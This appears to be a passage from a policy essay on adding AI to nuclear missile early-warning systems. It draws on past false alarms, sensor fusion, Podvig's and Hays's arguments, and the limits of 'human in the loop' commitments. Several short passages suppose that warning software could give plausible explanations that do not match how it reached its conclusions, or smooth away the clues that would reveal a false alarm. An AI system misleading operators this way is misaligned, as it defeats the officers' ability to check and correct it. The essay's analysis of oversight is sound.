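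AI could help with alarms like the one in 1995. Software that read launch notices and compared them with radar tracks might have identified the Norwegian rocket within a minute or two, if someone had given it Norway's notice.

Agahi also suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators can recognise a faulty sensor. This seems useful, but AI isn't always necessary. A simple program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the data that went into them could have caught the June 1980 fault, and NORAD installed one soon afterwards. Machine learning is more useful for faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

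### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Warning satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and wartime missile firings. Software trained on those records could become very good at recognising a rocket. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so the software has no real example of one to learn from. If designers trained it only on real alarms, it could get a perfect score by classifying every alarm as "no attack".

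Designers would therefore have to add simulated attacks, and the software would learn what they imagine an attack looks like. If every simulation contained hundreds of missiles, it might classify five as a false alarm, as Petrov did. Chatham House similarly argues that programmers could tell a warning system how many missiles to expect but couldn't foresee every possible event, and that a system trained in one environment may not work in another.

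Unfamiliar signals are a particular problem because software may force them into one of its existing categories. A learning system with nothing like the sunlight of 1983 in its training data could mistake it for missile launches, as Oko did, and report them with high confidence.

The Norwegian rocket would have been a hard case for software like Northrop Grumman's because it flew so much like a Trident. A program that relied on flight measurements might well have classified it as the Russian computers did. More examples of Tridents wouldn't have helped much, but the launch notice or a longer track would have.

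Software is much easier to test than people. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly confirms fewer than 1 in 1,000 false alarms, testers would need to run it through about 3,000 false alarms without a single error. A computer could do this overnight, while crews would need years. But the tests would mostly contain faults that engineers already know about, and the alarms of 1980 and 1983 came from faults they hadn't foreseen.

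Agahi argues that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. The Pentagon wants software that can read intelligence reports and launch notices, which would weaken this objection. But officers read the same reports, so they could count the same evidence twice. A week of alarming intelligence might lead the software to raise its estimate of the probability of an attack, and officers alarmed by the same intelligence might then raise it again.

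### How one number can hide a disagreement

Sensors often disagree, and a single assessment can hide this. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that month was 10%. When a satellite raised an alarm but a second sensor, which misses 30% of attacks, detected nothing, the alarm had about a 15% chance of being real.

Now suppose the crisis is milder, with a 3% chance of an attack that month, and the second sensor hasn't had time to take a reading. The chance that the warning is of a real attack is again about 15%. A screen that showed only this number would look the same in both situations, but the officers should find out whether the silent sensor is working in the severe crisis and wait for the second sensor's reading in the milder one.

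Combining the data in one program also weakens dual phenomenology. If the same software interprets both satellite and radar data, one error can make them appear to agree. If every command post receives the same assessment, their agreement doesn't independently confirm an attack, just as it didn't in November 1979, when command posts displayed the same false attack because they had received the same erroneous data.

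### Podvig's argument from the 1980 alarms

Podvig uses the false alarms of June 1980 to argue that having people in the process guarantees very little. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had instead shown an assessment produced by a sophisticated algorithm. Officers could have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if NORAD didn't know how the algorithm had reached its assessment.

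The missile counts in the 1980 false alarms were unusually easy to disbelieve because they kept changing and differed between command posts. Software designed to produce a coherent picture might remove these clues. It could send every post the same steady count and generate a plausible explanation for why the radars had not yet confirmed the attack.

However, the officers soon stopped believing the display and kept responding to it largely because their procedures required it, so the episode is better evidence that people follow rules than that they trust machines. A convincing AI assessment could still be dangerous, because officers might believe it as well as being required to respond to it.

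Podvig may be too pessimistic about the telephone call. NORAD couldn't explain the numbers on 3 June either, but its answer was useful because its staff had sensor data that hadn't passed through the faulty equipment. A call to a centre running an AI system could help in the same way if someone there has a direct feed from the sensors. If the staff have only the software's assessment, they can do little more than repeat it.

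Podvig also does not think AI is uniquely dangerous. Computers already process the information leaders would use to make a nuclear decision, and AI may differ from them only in degree. Podvig thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more. The 3 June alarm fits this view well, since the checklists probably did more than the display to prolong it.

### Showing officers the evidence

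Designers can make a screen show more of its evidence. The Defense Innovation Unit requires transparent reasoning, confidence scores and data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. Provenance would probably help the most. With it, officers in the 15% example could immediately see whether the second sensor had found nothing or hadn't yet looked.

Confidence scores are less helpful than they sound. In 1983, Oko gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating. Engineers can check a score only against cases where they know the answer. They could test whether 99% of the objects that scored 99% really were missiles, but they can't do the same for nuclear attacks. The screen should therefore make clear what the score refers to, because 99% confidence in a missile is very different from 99% confidence in a nuclear attack.

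Hays wants commanders to be able to follow an AI system's reasoning in simple steps, and wants independent teams to try to fool it. Hays admits that explaining a system may get harder as it becomes more capable. An explanation may also be clear but wrong, because software can give a sensible account of a conclusion it reached another way. Direct sensor data is a better check, though officers need practice to read it quickly.

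The best way to settle this would be to give trained crews simulated alarms in which the AI assessment is sometimes wrong. One group would get only the assessment, a second would also get an explanation, and a third would get the direct sensor data as well. Researchers could compare how many errors each group caught and how many real attacks it missed. No such test with missile-warning crews appears to be public.

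The Pentagon's request favours companies that can show faster and more accurate detection than existing systems. It has no criterion for whether operators catch the software's mistakes. A program could therefore do very well in the trials and still leave crews worse at rejecting false alarms.

AI might be safest in a separate program that searches for signs that an alarm is false, such as an exercise in progress, a launch notice or a missing satellite detection, and lists them beside the warning without changing it. Officers would lose little if the program found nothing, as long as they didn't treat an empty list as confirmation of an attack.

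### What "a human in the loop" requires

Keating observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that nearly everyone agrees on keeping a "human in the loop" for the decision to use nuclear weapons, and thinks people who say this probably imagine someone like Petrov. Strictly, a person "in the loop" must act before the system can proceed, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American officials say humans must be in "or at least on" the loop, which is a much weaker promise.

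In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment is valuable, but it covers the launch decision and not the information behind it, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would still have complied.

American law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this to the position of Biden and Xi, but the section's wording is narrower. It protects the steps that carry out an order after the President has decided. On warning, the section says only that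 AI could make early-warning networks more secure and that the government should use it carefully.

Cotton went further in his 2025 statement, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. Informing the President presumably includes missile warning. But a commander's statement to Congress is not law, and this one doesn't specify what the human must be able to do. The Defense Innovation Unit's request allows for people in the loop, people on the loop or fully automated workflows. That is consistent with Cotton's promise as long as the fully automated workflows aren't used for nuclear warning, but the shared systems could make this hard to ensure.

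None of these commitments sets aside time for the human to think. Hays warns that faster processing could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a warning and leave too little time to deliberate. Hays compares this risk to the 1988 case in which the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. A useful rule would require that any time AI saves be used to check the warning. For submarine attacks, where there may be no time to save, a decision not to launch on warning would help far more.

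They don't secure independent evidence either. Dual phenomenology partly secures it, but it was written for sensors and doesn't require separate software. Governments could extend it by requiring that officers receive data from at least one satellite or radar without any AI processing. SAC's rule after June 1980 is a good model because it specified which data the duty officer had to compare before alerting the bombers.

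The authority to disagree is also missing. A more obedient officer than Petrov could have been in the loop and passed on the computer's mistake. But letting one officer suppress a warning would be dangerous if the attack were real. It would be better to send the AI assessment and the officer's objection up the chain of command together, with a note of what evidence could show which is right.

In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct a fail-safe review that takes AI into account, examining how its systems could fail dangerously. Both proposals are sensible, particularly since the 2024 agreement covers only two nuclear-armed countries.

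Checking another country's compliance would be difficult. No government is likely to let a rival inspect its warning software, and engineers could change the software soon after an inspection. Hayes suggests that nuclear-armed states at least share their early-warning procedures. Russian officers could then learn whether their American counterparts must look at direct sensor data before confirming an AI assessment, though they would have to trust that the Americans follow those procedures.
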